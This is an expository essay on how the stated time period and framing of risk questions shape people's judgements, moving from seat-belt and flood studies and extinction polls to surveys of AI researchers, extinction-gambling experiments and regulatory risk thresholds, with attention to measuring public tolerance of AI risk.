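In the 1970s few motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts saved lives. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), suggested that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. By their estimate, one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. But the average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1%, and that of at least one disabling injury is about 33%.

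They tested the two descriptions on 79 people, mostly students, who answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper. One randomly chosen group read the odds for a single trip, and the other read the odds for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 10% thought the information would change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. In the single-trip group, 54% supported a law requiring seat belts or air bags, compared with 78% in the lifetime group.

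The groups also read opposite advice, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the time period. The single-trip group read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that it was "quite important". Slovic and his co-authors also warned that the new intentions might not last, since every safe trip would again make belts seem a waste of effort.

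Lengthening the period shouldn't change a decision about seat belts, because a driver who makes 40,000 trips also has to fasten the belt 40,000 times. If the protection is worth the effort on one trip, it is worth it on all of them. The lifetime group was told the total danger but not the total effort. A question about AI could have the same imbalance if it compared a century of risk with a benefit that sounded like a single event, such as a cure for cancer.

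*The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) reports a similar effect for floods. In two studies, people who were given the flood risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than those given the risk for one year. For example, a 1% yearly chance of a flood is a 26% chance of at least one flood over 30 years. In the second study, participants' own experience of flooding influenced how they interpreted the information. In a third study, people who had looked at photographs of flooded houses perceived more risk than a control group.

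These studies measured perceived danger, and people may have been reacting more to the larger percentage than to the longer period. Comparing a group told 1% over one year with a group told 1% over 30 years would help separate the two, because the percentage is the same but the yearly risk differs by a factor of about 30. If both groups felt equally threatened, they would have mostly ignored the period.

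### Insurance against rare losses

One explanation for the seat-belt result is that people ignore a danger when its probability seems close to zero, because they can't worry about everything. A longer period may raise the probability to a level they notice. As evidence, Slovic and colleagues cite a farm-management game in which players could insure against five natural hazards. The chance of a loss ranged from 0.2% to 25%, and the rarer hazards caused bigger losses, so the average loss was the same for all five. Each policy cost $500. Only 33% of players insured against the rarest hazard, which would have made them lose the farm, while 73% insured against the most common.

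A later laboratory experiment found the opposite. When the average loss and the insurer's mark-up were held constant, participants bought more insurance against less likely events. So people don't always neglect rare losses, and neglect can't fully explain why a longer period makes them more cautious.

The effect has held up better than that explanation. Drivers and homeowners make the same decision repeatedly, usually without an accident or a flood, and this experience can lead people to ignore stated odds. In six high-stakes experiments, researchers tested whether people would still respond to a probability stated for a longer period under these conditions. The effect persisted, and its size did not change.

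In another experiment, people preferred insurance that lasted longer. *Demand for fixed-price multi-year contracts* describes an online game, played for significant real money, in which a hurricane could damage participants' property in either of two periods. They could buy cover for one period, cover for both, or none. When prices matched average losses, more than five times as many people favoured the two-period contract as the one-period contract. Demand for it remained high even when it cost 5% or 10% more than the average loss. The researchers' explanation is that people like a stable price, and the result doesn't show that the longer period made the hurricane seem more dangerous.

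If the pattern for accidents and floods extends to AI, more people would accept "a 0.1% risk each year" than "a 9.5% risk over the next 100 years", even if the question explained that the danger was the same every year. A developer who wanted a favourable poll would therefore state the yearly figure, and a campaigner for a ban the figure for the century. The size of the difference is hard to guess because drivers and homeowners were deciding about their own protection, which they could buy cheaply, whereas refusing an AI risk may mean giving up a large benefit for everybody.

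### Extinction over 50, 100 and 500 years

People give higher estimates of extinction risk for longer periods. In July 2018, 395 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk typed in their estimates of the percentage chance that humans would go extinct within 50, 100 and 500 years. The middle column of figures below is calculated from their median estimate for 50 years, and the last column from their median for 500 years, both with a constant yearly risk.

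| Period | Median answer | Constant risk, from the 50-year answer | Constant risk, from the 500-year answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 1% | 2.2% |
| 100 years | 5% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 500 years | 20% | 9.6% | 20% |

The medians for 100 and 500 years both imply a yearly risk of about 0.05%, but the 50-year median implies only 0.02%. Taken literally, the three medians together imply a yearly risk of 0.02% for the first 50 years, 0.08% for the next 50 and 0.04% for the remaining 400. Someone could hold this view if, for example, they expect the most dangerous technologies to arrive late this century.

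Rounding is a simpler explanation. A person who believed in a constant risk of 0.05% a year should have answered 2.5% for 50 years, but hardly anyone would type that number. For the 50-year period, 34% of participants answered zero and 19% answered 1%.

Each participant answered for all three periods, in random order, so they could fairly easily keep their answers in proportion. A better test would give each person only one period. The level of the answers was much less stable than the proportions. Earlier polls of Mechanical Turk workers had also asked about the next 50 years, and their medians ranged from 0.00001% to 1%. People may adjust sensibly for time but start from a nearly arbitrary figure, just as Ariely and colleagues' participants did when they asked for more money to listen to a longer noise.

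The participants were surprisingly confident in their estimates. On a scale from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure"), their median confidence was 80 for the 50-year estimate and 57 for the 500-year estimate. Yet 49 of them volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction.

### Polls with several horizons, or none

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how likely the human race was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years. Of those asked, 18% said this was at least somewhat likely within 10 years, and 51% said so for 1,000 years. Adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 or over to say so for the 10-year period (30% compared with 13%), but the gap narrowed for longer periods.

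The share who considered the end likely nearly tripled when the period became 100 times longer. That much smaller increase doesn't show that people neglected the period. Someone who puts the risk at 30% for the decade and 90% for the millennium counts once in each total, and someone who thinks the risk negligible in both periods counts in neither. Researchers would need each person's probabilities to check whether answers grow as they should, and verbal categories don't provide them.

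In the same poll, 44% said that AI in particular was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but that question set no time limit. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents might have been thinking of the very distant future. In its own April poll, the figure rose from 9% of adults for the ten-year question to 22% for the 50-year one. That increase is reasonable, since a constant risk that comes to 5% over ten years comes to 23% over 50. But 9%, 22% and 44% can't be combined to estimate how fear grows with time, because the two organisations also used different answer categories.

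Public figures often leave out the period too. The odds of 10% and 20% that Axios reported in September 2026 had no time limit, but Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Over a century, that chance would exceed 65% if the danger continued at the same rate, but would be little higher than the ten-year figure if the danger passed once people had learned to control the technology. A respondent comparing her own limit with a quoted "10%" needs to know what period the speaker means.

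### AI researchers and the 100-year limit

The best test of a time limit in a question about AI extinction comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2024 preprint by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the full results. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause it, another added "within the next 100 years", and the third asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause.

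| Cause and period | People | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The time limit made little difference. The median did not change, and with groups of this size the difference between the means could be due to chance. The gap between 47% and 41%, however, is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

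This could mean that the researchers paid little attention to the time limit, or that they expected nearly all of the danger to come within a century. The second possibility makes sense, because even a constant risk of 0.01% a year leads to a total risk of more than 60% over 10,000 years. Anyone who gives 5% for all time must think that the danger will either end or become extremely small.

The same researchers' forecasts of AI progress leave it unclear how much of the danger falls inside the limit. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, which puts most of the danger well inside it. But when asked about automating every occupation, they put the 50% date at 2116, only seven years before the limit, so much of the danger could fall outside it.

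Changing the cause had a larger effect than the time limit did. The median for extinction through loss of control over AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, although the first is one form of the second and so should be no more likely. The wording may have made extinction easier to imagine by reminding respondents of a particular way it could happen. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians, so the result is probably not a fluke.

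Katja Grace, who leads the survey, uses the 100-year version of the question to defend its main finding. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she argues that a person who sees a 5% risk within 100 years must see at least a 5% risk over all time, so the median researcher's figure is at least 5% on either question. This is correct, but a figure for all time doesn't show how much of the risk falls in the next 20 years, the period a regulator may need. The Harvard audience survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* has the same limitation because it used the version without a time limit.

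### Fixing the year or the probability

Researchers can ask when an uncertain event will happen in two ways. In a fixed-year question, they give a date and ask for the probability that the event will have happened by then. In a fixed-probability question, they give a probability and ask for the date by which the event is that likely to have happened. Someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked about 20 years and "20 years" when asked about a 50% chance.

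*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave different forecasts when asked how likely an event was within a fixed number of years than when asked how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability. The format affected every prediction question, and earlier forecasting research gave no clear guidance on which was more accurate. The difference remained in 2023, when Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that outperform people at every task, the forecast reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-year format and after 17 years in the fixed-probability format.

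These were forecasts of technical progress, but the gap between them matters for risk. If the chance of such machines arriving were the same every year, a 50% chance within 34 years would mean an 18% chance in the first decade, while a 50% chance within 17 years would mean 33%. A government deciding how urgently to regulate could reach different conclusions depending on which forecast it used, even though both came from the same group of experts.

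A survey about consciousness in AI produced a less clear result. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would be able to feel and perceive the world from its own point of view. When members of the public were asked how likely this was by 2100, their median answer was 60%. When they were asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%, their median answer was 2075. The researchers' median answers to the same two questions were 70% and 2100.

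The second format did not let respondents answer "never", which could explain much of this. In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that no AI system would ever have such experiences. For someone with that view, the probability that one ever will is 75%, so no date correctly answers the 90% question. After Dreksler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each respondent's answers, the median forecasts in the two formats no longer differed significantly. The two formats therefore don't always produce a gap like the one in the survey of AI researchers.

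The lack of a "never" option would be an even bigger problem for questions about extinction, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of AI ever causing it could not name a date by which the chance reaches 10%. A fixed-probability question makes more sense for measuring tolerance. Instead of asking how much risk people would accept over 20 years, a researcher could ask how many years of AI development they would want in return for a total risk of 1%. A person's answers to the two questions should agree, but the 2023 forecasts suggest they might not.

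### Questions that assume the technology will arrive

Some AI researchers think the extinction questions in the 2023 survey were loaded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that several questions told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task. He declined to take part. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen, or what the AI could do and when. Grace replied that it is important to find out whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

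Dietterich's objection applies to one of the two kinds of question about extinction. For that question, all respondents assumed that such machines would exist and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The three questions in the table above don't include this assumption. If the assumption had inflated the answers, the question that included it should have produced higher figures. But its mean was 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the other three, and its median was also 5%.

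This comparison doesn't completely rule out effects of the survey's design. People who must divide 100% among five outcomes may assign less to the worst one. Respondents also answered the three extinction questions at the end of the survey, after being told to assume that the machines would exist, and may still have had that assumption in mind.

Van Erven's complaint about timing is harder to answer. Assuming that a technology will exist "at some point" doesn't set a date when the danger begins. Two respondents could both think that such machines carry a 5% risk in their first decade, but if one expects them in 2030 and the other in 2150, they would give very different answers about the risk this century.

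### Distant risks and lasting risks

A risk that lies far off is different from one that is spread over many years, and people may have good reasons to treat them differently. Economists usually give less weight to a cost the later it comes, which they call *discounting*. At a discount rate *r*, a harm of size *H* that occurs in *t* years counts today as

*H* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

"A 9.5% chance of catastrophe within 100 years" could describe three risks. The whole risk could fall in the coming year, it could be spread out as 0.1% in each of the next 100 years, or it could all fall in the hundredth year. At a discount rate of 3% a year, these three risks are equivalent to immediate risks of 9.2%, 3.1% and 0.5% respectively. Someone who discounted at that rate and would accept an immediate risk of 1% would accept a 19% risk of the same catastrophe 100 years from now.

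Many philosophers reject discounting lives merely because they come later. Money today can earn interest, and people in the future may be richer, but neither fact makes a death in a hundred years less bad than a death now.

Dana could still prefer a distant risk without discounting anything. If humanity goes extinct in 100 years instead of next year, several more generations live in between. A distant danger also leaves time to find a remedy or to stop. And if she cares mainly about herself and her family, a catastrophe after their deaths matters less to her. So accepting more risk in the hundredth year than in the first doesn't show that she misunderstood the question.

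In the flood studies, a longer period made people feel more threatened even though much of the danger was further in the future. Any discounting of later danger was therefore too weak to outweigh the larger total risk. This might not hold for extinction, because a century, unlike 30 years, extends beyond the lives of nearly all adult respondents.

### What an AI tolerance question must specify

A question about acceptable risk that mentions only "a 1% risk of AI catastrophe" leaves respondents to choose the period. The question must at least specify a start date, an end date, the total probability between them, and how the danger is spread over that time, because the same total can mean a brief crisis or a permanent hazard. If the danger depends on companies building a certain kind of system, the question should also state whether the percentage already accounts for the chance that they never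 build it.

Respondents should also know how long the benefits would last, because a century of risk for ten years of faster economic growth is a worse trade than the same risk for a century of better medicine. They should also know whether governments could halt development if the danger proved greater than expected, since accepting 0.1% for one year with an annual review commits them to much less than accepting 0.1% a year for a century.

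Researchers could ask, "Suppose companies build AI that outperforms people at every task in 2035. From then until 2125, it would halve deaths from cancer and heart disease. What is the highest total chance you would accept of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity between 2035 and 2125? Assume that all the danger comes before 2055 and that nobody can reverse the decision." The question is long, and some respondents would probably skip much of it.

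A split-ballot experiment could show whether respondents had understood the dates. One group would answer the original question, and the other would read the same text but be asked for the highest total chance they would accept between 2035 and 2055. All of the danger comes before 2055 in both versions, so both groups would be weighing the same risk against the same benefits, and their median limits should be equal. If the first group accepted a much higher risk, its members would have treated the longer period as a reason to allow more danger, even though the question ruled out any danger in the extra 70 years.

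## Choice tasks with a risk of losing everything

Survey experiments can't show which of two conflicting risk limits is better, because nobody knows the right answer. Some psychologists therefore study games in which one bad draw can permanently end a player's earnings. The odds and payoffs are fixed, so researchers can calculate the best strategy and compare people's choices with it. They can also pay people according to how they play, which gives players a reason to think carefully that survey respondents don't have.

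### The Extinction Gambling Task

In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024), 157 people each made 100 choices between two lotteries. The safe lottery paid 1p half the time and nothing otherwise. The risky one had a 47.5% chance of paying 10p, a 47.5% chance of paying nothing and a 5% chance of "extinction". After an extinction, the piggy bank on the screen turned into a mushroom cloud, and the player had to sit through the remaining rounds earning nothing. Participants knew all the odds and the number of rounds, and had 20 practice rounds first. They received their winnings plus a flat $1.50.

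The 90 participants in the Keep version kept whatever they had earned before the extinction. The 67 participants in the Lose version lost that as well.

Existing theories made conflicting predictions about how people would play. Even within prospect theory, overweighting small probabilities should make people avoid the risky lottery, while caring less about each further loss should make them readier to gamble. People who learn about rare events from experience tend to act as if those events were even rarer than they are. Extinction is an extreme case because no living person can have experienced it.

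### Working out the best strategy

The best strategy comes from starting at the last choice and working backwards. Suppose that Dana, the nurse from earlier sections, plays a shorter game with three choices. The safe option always pays £1. The gamble has a 50% chance of paying £3 and a 50% chance of extinction. In the Keep version, her average earnings from each point onwards are:

- third choice: £1 if she plays safe, or 0.5 × £3 = £1.50 if she gambles
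- second choice: £1 + £1.50 = £2.50 if she plays safe, or 0.5 × (£3 + £1.50) = £2.25 if she gambles
- first choice: £1 + £2.50 = £3.50 if she plays safe, or 0.5 × (£3 + £2.50) = £2.75 if she gambles

She should therefore play safe twice and then gamble, because by the last choice she has no future earnings to lose. In the Lose version, gambling once at any point gives her a 50% chance of ending with £5, an average of £2.50, and each further gamble lowers that average. Playing safe throughout gives her £3, so she should never gamble.

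The same reasoning gives a simple rule for the full game. The risky lottery pays 4.75p on average and the safe one 0.5p, so gambling gains 4.25p but brings a 5% chance of losing whatever is at stake. If *S* is the amount that extinction would take away, gambling pays when

0.05 · *S* < 4.25p, or *S* < 85p

In the Keep version, *S* includes only future earnings. These fall below 85p when 43 choices remain after the current one, so the best strategy is to play safe for the first 56 choices and gamble on the last 44. A player who does this has a 10% chance of surviving to the end, but earns about £1.13 on average, compared with 50p for playing safe throughout.

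In the Lose version, *S* also includes the money already in the piggy bank. A player who always chose the safe lottery would expect to finish with about 50p, so gambling is worthwhile at the start. Each gamble survived adds about 4.5p to that total, and after eight of them *S* passes 85p. A player who wins 10p several times in a row should stop sooner, and one who keeps drawing nothing should continue longer. About two-thirds of players who followed this strategy would survive.

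### How people played

Halfway through the 100 rounds, an estimated 47% of choices were risky in the Keep version, compared with 10% in the Lose version. As the rounds went on, participants gambled more often in the Keep version and less often in the Lose version, as the best strategies require. Maier and colleagues found the decline in the Lose version remarkable because they had needed a computer to find the best strategy for that version and had not expected that strategy to start with gambling.

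In the Keep version, 23% of participants survived to the end, significantly more than the 10% expected under the best strategy, which the researchers interpret as excessive caution. But the survival rate doesn't show when people gambled. At round 50, participants were gambling almost half the time, while a player following the best strategy would not yet have gambled at all. They seem to have gambled too much early on, when they had most to lose, and too little later. *Risky choices with potentially 'fatal' outcomes*, a conference abstract by Maier, Kellen and colleagues from the year before, also reported far too much gambling in the early rounds.

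In the Lose version, 57% of players survived, compared with 67% under the best strategy. That gap could be due to chance, but 67 players are too few to reliably detect a moderate tendency to gamble too much.

Players also had little to gain from finding the exact best strategy, which may partly explain why they departed from it. Gambling on the first choice in the Keep version costs only about 1.4p on average, and someone who gambled all 100 times would still expect to earn 94p.

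### Three errors

*Decision making under extinction risk* reports three experiments with the task, covering three types of extinction and near-extinction events. Participants again chose broadly sensible strategies, but loss chasing, scope insensitivity and neglect of opportunity cost affected their decisions.

Loss chasing means taking more risk after a loss in the hope of winning the money back. According to *Clean Slate*, experiments by Imas found that people did this when a loss only lowered their running balance, but took less risk after they had handed over the money. In the Lose version, some extra gambling after bad luck is sensible because a player with little in the piggy bank has less to lose, so only gambling more than this is an error.

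Neglect of opportunity cost means overlooking what a choice prevents someone from doing later. It matters most in the Keep version, where extinction takes away only future earnings. A player who considers one round at a time compares 4.75p with 0.5p and always gambles.

Scope insensitivity, which appeared earlier in people's payments for safer cars, here means responding too little to the number of rounds lost to extinction. With 20 choices left in the Keep version, gambling puts about 59p of future earnings at risk, so the 5% chance of extinction has an expected cost of 3p and the gamble is worthwhile. With 80 choices left, about £1.03 is at risk, the expected cost is 5.1p, and playing safe is better. Someone who thinks of both 20 and 80 as just "many rounds" will make the same choice in both cases.

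### Whether any risk or how much risk

People also respond too little to the size of much smaller risks. In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) gave 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per thousand, and had them choose between two gambles. The riskier gamble offered bigger gains but had a small chance of losing every point. The safer gamble had no such chance for one group and a one-in-10,000 chance for the other group, for whom the riskier gamble was 15 times as likely to lose everything.

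People slightly preferred the option free of this danger when there was one, but when both options carried some danger, a clear majority chose the riskier one. The researchers think people notice whether there is a risk of losing everything but largely ignore its size, so they choose based on the gains when both options carry that risk. The number of points at stake made no detectable difference.

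Neither choice was a serious mistake in that experiment, because the gambles had similar average values. In a second experiment, with 485 people, the chances of losing everything were ten times higher and the safer gamble was much better. Most people who could lose everything under either option still chose the riskier one.

Participants in both experiments also chose a strategy for 2,000 plays, which a computer would simulate. Over that many plays, the 15-in-10,000 risk in the first experiment gives a 95% chance of losing everything at least once. People were somewhat more cautious than in the single choice, so thinking about many repetitions seems to make people more careful, as it does with seat belts. But among those whose options both carried a risk of losing everything and who stuck to one gamble throughout, participants in the first experiment still slightly favoured the riskier gamble,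 and those in the second showed no clear preference, even though the safer one was much better.

If answers about AI follow the same pattern, people might accept more risk when a question mentions that a world without advanced AI also risks catastrophe, for example from pandemics. A question that mentions only the danger from AI makes refusal look completely safe.

### Paying to reduce the risk

In another experiment, the risk was already there and participants decided how much to pay to reduce it. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a game of 100 rounds in which the chance of extinction was 2.5%, 5% or 10%. Extinction wiped out the player's whole bonus and ended further earnings. Players could spend their earnings on protection, and every 2p halved the risk in that round.

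Halving a risk *r* saves, on average, *r*/2 of whatever is at stake, so it is worth 2p only if *r*/2 times the stake exceeds 2p. For a player with £1 at stake, counting both past and future earnings, *r* must be above 4%.

| Chance of extinction | Value of first halving | Value of second halving | Value of third halving | Best spending | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.25p | 0.6p | 0.3p | nothing | 2.5% |
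| 5% | 2.5p | 1.25p | 0.6p | 2p | 2.5% |
| 10% | 5p | 2.5p | 1.25p | 4p | 2.5% |

The best policy brings all three risks down to the same level. With more at stake, that level would be lower.

Participants spent too much on small risks and too little on larger ones. They also failed to adjust their spending properly during the game, and they went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. A player who paid 2p every round would make the same kind of error, wasting money when the risk was 2.5% and cutting a 10% risk only to 5%. People in the airbag survey also responded weakly to the size of a risk, but in this game the error cost participants real money, so hypothetical questions can't be the only cause.

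### Dividing a budget between several risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation that works to prevent human extinction. Participants divided a hypothetical $100 million among efforts to prevent three independent disasters, with the goal of minimising the chance that any of them happened. Unlike the gambling tasks, this one had no real stakes, because participants received $3 however well they did.

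Humanity survives only if it avoids all three disasters, so the chance of survival is the product of three probabilities:

(*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) · (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂) · (*s*₃ + *a*₃*v*₃)

Here *s* is the chance of avoiding a disaster with no spending, *v* is the amount spent on avoiding it, and *a* is the increase in that chance per dollar. Elga and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two disasters that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it gives humanity a 3.6% chance of surviving both disasters (9% × 40%) rather than a 3.2% chance (4% × 80%).

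If an extra dollar raises the chance of surviving one disaster from *s* to *s* + *a*, it raises overall survival by the proportion *a*/*s*, so money should go first to the disaster where *a*/*s* is highest. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of surviving one disaster and 60% of surviving another, and spending the whole budget on either would raise its survival chance by 20 points. Spending everything on the first gives a 24% chance of surviving both, an even split gives 21%, and spending everything on the second gives 16%.

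Participants divided the money too evenly. Their average allocations had an entropy of 1.03, compared with 0.83 for the best allocations. Entropy measures evenness and reaches 1.10 when all three shares are equal. Averaging exaggerates the evenness somewhat, because if half of the participants put everything on one disaster and half on another, the average looks like an even split.

Participants understood that money should go where it does the most good, but they gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to participants' choices, with one weight for the existing chance of survival and another for how much money would help. The weight on how much money would help was 2.39, not far below the 2.98 that best reproduced the optimal allocations. The weight on the existing chance of survival was only 0.97, compared with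 3.63. Someone who added the probabilities instead of multiplying them would have put the whole budget on the disaster where money helped most, so participants weren't simply doing that.

This matters less for AI than the 4% example suggests. One problem in the experiment had three disasters with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which left humanity less than a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving them all. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed that multiplying has little effect when every risk is close to zero. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance is worth only 10% more than the same increase in the second. With a 5% risk from AI and a 1% risk from pandemics, a small reduction in the AI risk is worth about 4% more than the same reduction in the pandemic risk.

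An even split may also be a sensible habit outside the laboratory. The experiment assumed that the last million dollars spent on a disaster would do as much good as the first. In practice, people usually take the cheapest and most effective measures first, which is a reason to divide money among disasters.

### When instructions stress survival

The first 783 participants read how much their spending would reduce the chance of each disaster. Another 797 saw the same problems but read how much their spending would increase the chance of avoiding each disaster. A third group of 492 read the same wording as the second group and also saw the factor by which spending the full budget would multiply each chance of avoiding disaster, which spared them part of the calculation.

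Neither change helped. People still divided the money too evenly, and their average allocations were similar to those in the original version (correlations of 0.83 and 0.90). The extra factor seems to have confused people, since 59% of that group failed an attention check, compared with about a third in each of the other groups.

Elga and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the wording. One of their tests could not have detected a difference, because it compared the average share of the budget given to a disaster, and with three disasters that average is always one-third. They also found no significant effect using a regression designed for shares, which is more convincing evidence. Some doubt remains because, with the survival wording, the fitted weight on the existing chance of survival fell from 0.97 to 0.34, even further from the optimum. If the wording did have an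 effect, it probably made the allocations slightly worse.

They suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets instead, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the total risk, but they did not test this format. A minister could then compare a budget that cuts the chance of any disaster by three percentage points with one that cuts it by four, without multiplying anything.

### Why wording mattered less here

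In the disease problem, changing "saved" to "die" moved many people from one programme to the other. Elga and colleagues made a similar change and found little effect. One reason may be that their task, unlike the disease problem, had no certain option that could look like a gain in one version and a loss in the other.

The instructions also told participants what to aim for. People asked about acceptable AI risk have to decide for themselves how much lives, cures and future generations matter, and wording can influence that decision. Schubert and colleagues found that describing the future differently greatly changed how many people considered extinction uniquely bad. They suggest that rewording may have unusually large effects on this subject because the questions are hard and most people haven't thought much about them. The budget problem was also hard and unfamiliar, so difficulty alone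 doesn't make answers depend on wording. People may also have to be unsure what to aim for.

Weak sensitivity to size, by contrast, appears in both kinds of research. People offered too little extra for a better airbag, ignored a fifteenfold difference in the chance of losing everything and underspent on a 10% risk. People may also neglect the future in both. Players overlooked the earnings that extinction would cost them, and some of Schubert and colleagues' participants seem to have overlooked humanity's future unless the question reminded them of it. These two results may have different causes, since the first concerns choices about pennies and the second a moral judgement.

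### From a lost bonus to extinction

A player who goes extinct in these games loses a pound or so and gets on with the day. Perfors and Van Dam point out that researchers can't ethically expose participants to a real catastrophe. Small stakes don't make the games useless for studying how people reason, but they do mean that nobody can read a tolerance for AI risk from them. In the Keep version, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for one gamble is

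4.5p / (5p + future earnings)

The limit is 18% with 20p of future earnings and 4.3% with £1. Both limits come from the payoffs the researchers chose, and neither measures how much people value humanity's survival.

People who take risks in one task may not take them in others. In a separate experiment, the same participants completed three questionnaires about risk-taking and four decision tasks. They generally behaved consistently within each task, but there was little evidence that their behaviour carried over to the other tasks or matched their questionnaire answers. A cautious player in the Extinction Gambling Task might therefore set a high limit on acceptable risk in a survey about AI, or the reverse.

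Players in the games also know the probabilities, so they don't have to wonder whether a 5% risk is really 0.01% or 50%. Forecasters disagree about AI by much more than that. Humanity also has no scheduled last round, whereas the best strategy in the Keep version accepts a 90% chance of extinction only because the game is about to end anyway.

Players in these experiments decide alone and bear all the consequences, while an AI developer imposes risks on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose ten players each have £1 at stake and share a 2.5% risk of extinction, and any of them can pay 2p to halve it for everybody. Paying would save the group an average of 12.5p but save the payer only 1.25p, so a selfish player who understood the game would not pay. *Stage 1 Registered Report* describes a plan to compare individual play with a similar group game. The researchers intend to test whether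 teaching people the best strategy or letting groups vote does more to reduce excessive risk-taking. The results could help show whether people take too much risk because they misunderstand it or because they fail to cooperate.

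## How AI risk thresholds are set and where public tolerance enters

In the extinction games, researchers could calculate how much risk was worth taking because they had chosen the payoffs. A government that wants to set a limit for AI risk has no such payoffs. The usual methods are to look at the risks people already run, copy limits from other industries, or weigh costs against benefits. All three involve choosing a unit, a period and a comparison, much like the choices made in writing a survey question.

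### Risks people already run

In a 1969 article in *Science*, the engineer Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from economic data. He compared each activity's risk, measured as the chance of death per hour of exposure, with its benefit, which he estimated from what people spent on it or earned from it. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from imposed ones, such as electricity generation. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He suggested that people seem to judge other risks by comparing them with the risk of dying from disease, which is about one in a million per hour.

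Measuring risk per hour of exposure suits skiing better than AI, which could kill people whether or not they were using it. A limit of one in a million per hour for voluntary risks would allow a person exposed all year round a 0.9% yearly risk of death. A limit 1,000 times lower, for imposed risks, would allow about one in 114,000 a year. Dana, the nurse from earlier sections, chooses to use a chatbot at work but has no say in what its developer builds next. Classifying her exposure as voluntary rather than imposed would raise the limit by a factor of 1,000, though the danger would be the same.

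Framing can also affect behaviour. If motorists in the 1970s left their seat belts off because they were thinking about one trip at a time, anyone who inferred a risk limit from their driving would wrongly assume they were willing to run the risk over a lifetime. Other people drive on dangerous roads because they have no other way to get to work, so their driving shows what risk they put up with rather than what they find acceptable.

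### Limits for factories and reactors

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, published tolerability limits for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended the approach to other hazards in 2001. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, and one below a much lower limit is "broadly acceptable". For risks between the two limits, operators must keep making reductions until the cost of any more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

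The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead set its 1986 safety goals as a share of other risks. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Americans' yearly risk of death was about 5 in 10,000 from accidents and 2 in 1,000 from cancer, which gives the US figures below.

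| Who is at risk | Limit on the chance of death per person per year | Total over 75 years at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| British workers, upper limit | 1 in 1,000 | 7.2% |
| British public, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | 0.75% |
| Anyone in Britain, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million | 0.0075% |
| Americans near a reactor, prompt death | 1 in 2 million | 0.004% |
| Americans near a reactor, cancer | 1 in 500,000 | 0.015% |

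The US goals cap risk at 0.1% of people's other risks, so the limits depend heavily on which other risks the regulator counts. Americans' risk of dying from any cause was a little under 0.9% a year, and 0.1% of that is about 17 times the limit for prompt deaths.

An individual limit can in principle apply to AI, since each person's risk of dying from AI is at least as high as the risk that AI causes extinction. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, the AI experts' median estimate of 3% by 2100 is about one in 2,500 a year. That is four times the upper limit for the British public, so AI would be unacceptable by the British standard. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 20,000 a year, which falls in the middle band, where AI would be tolerable if developers did everything reasonable to reduce the risk.

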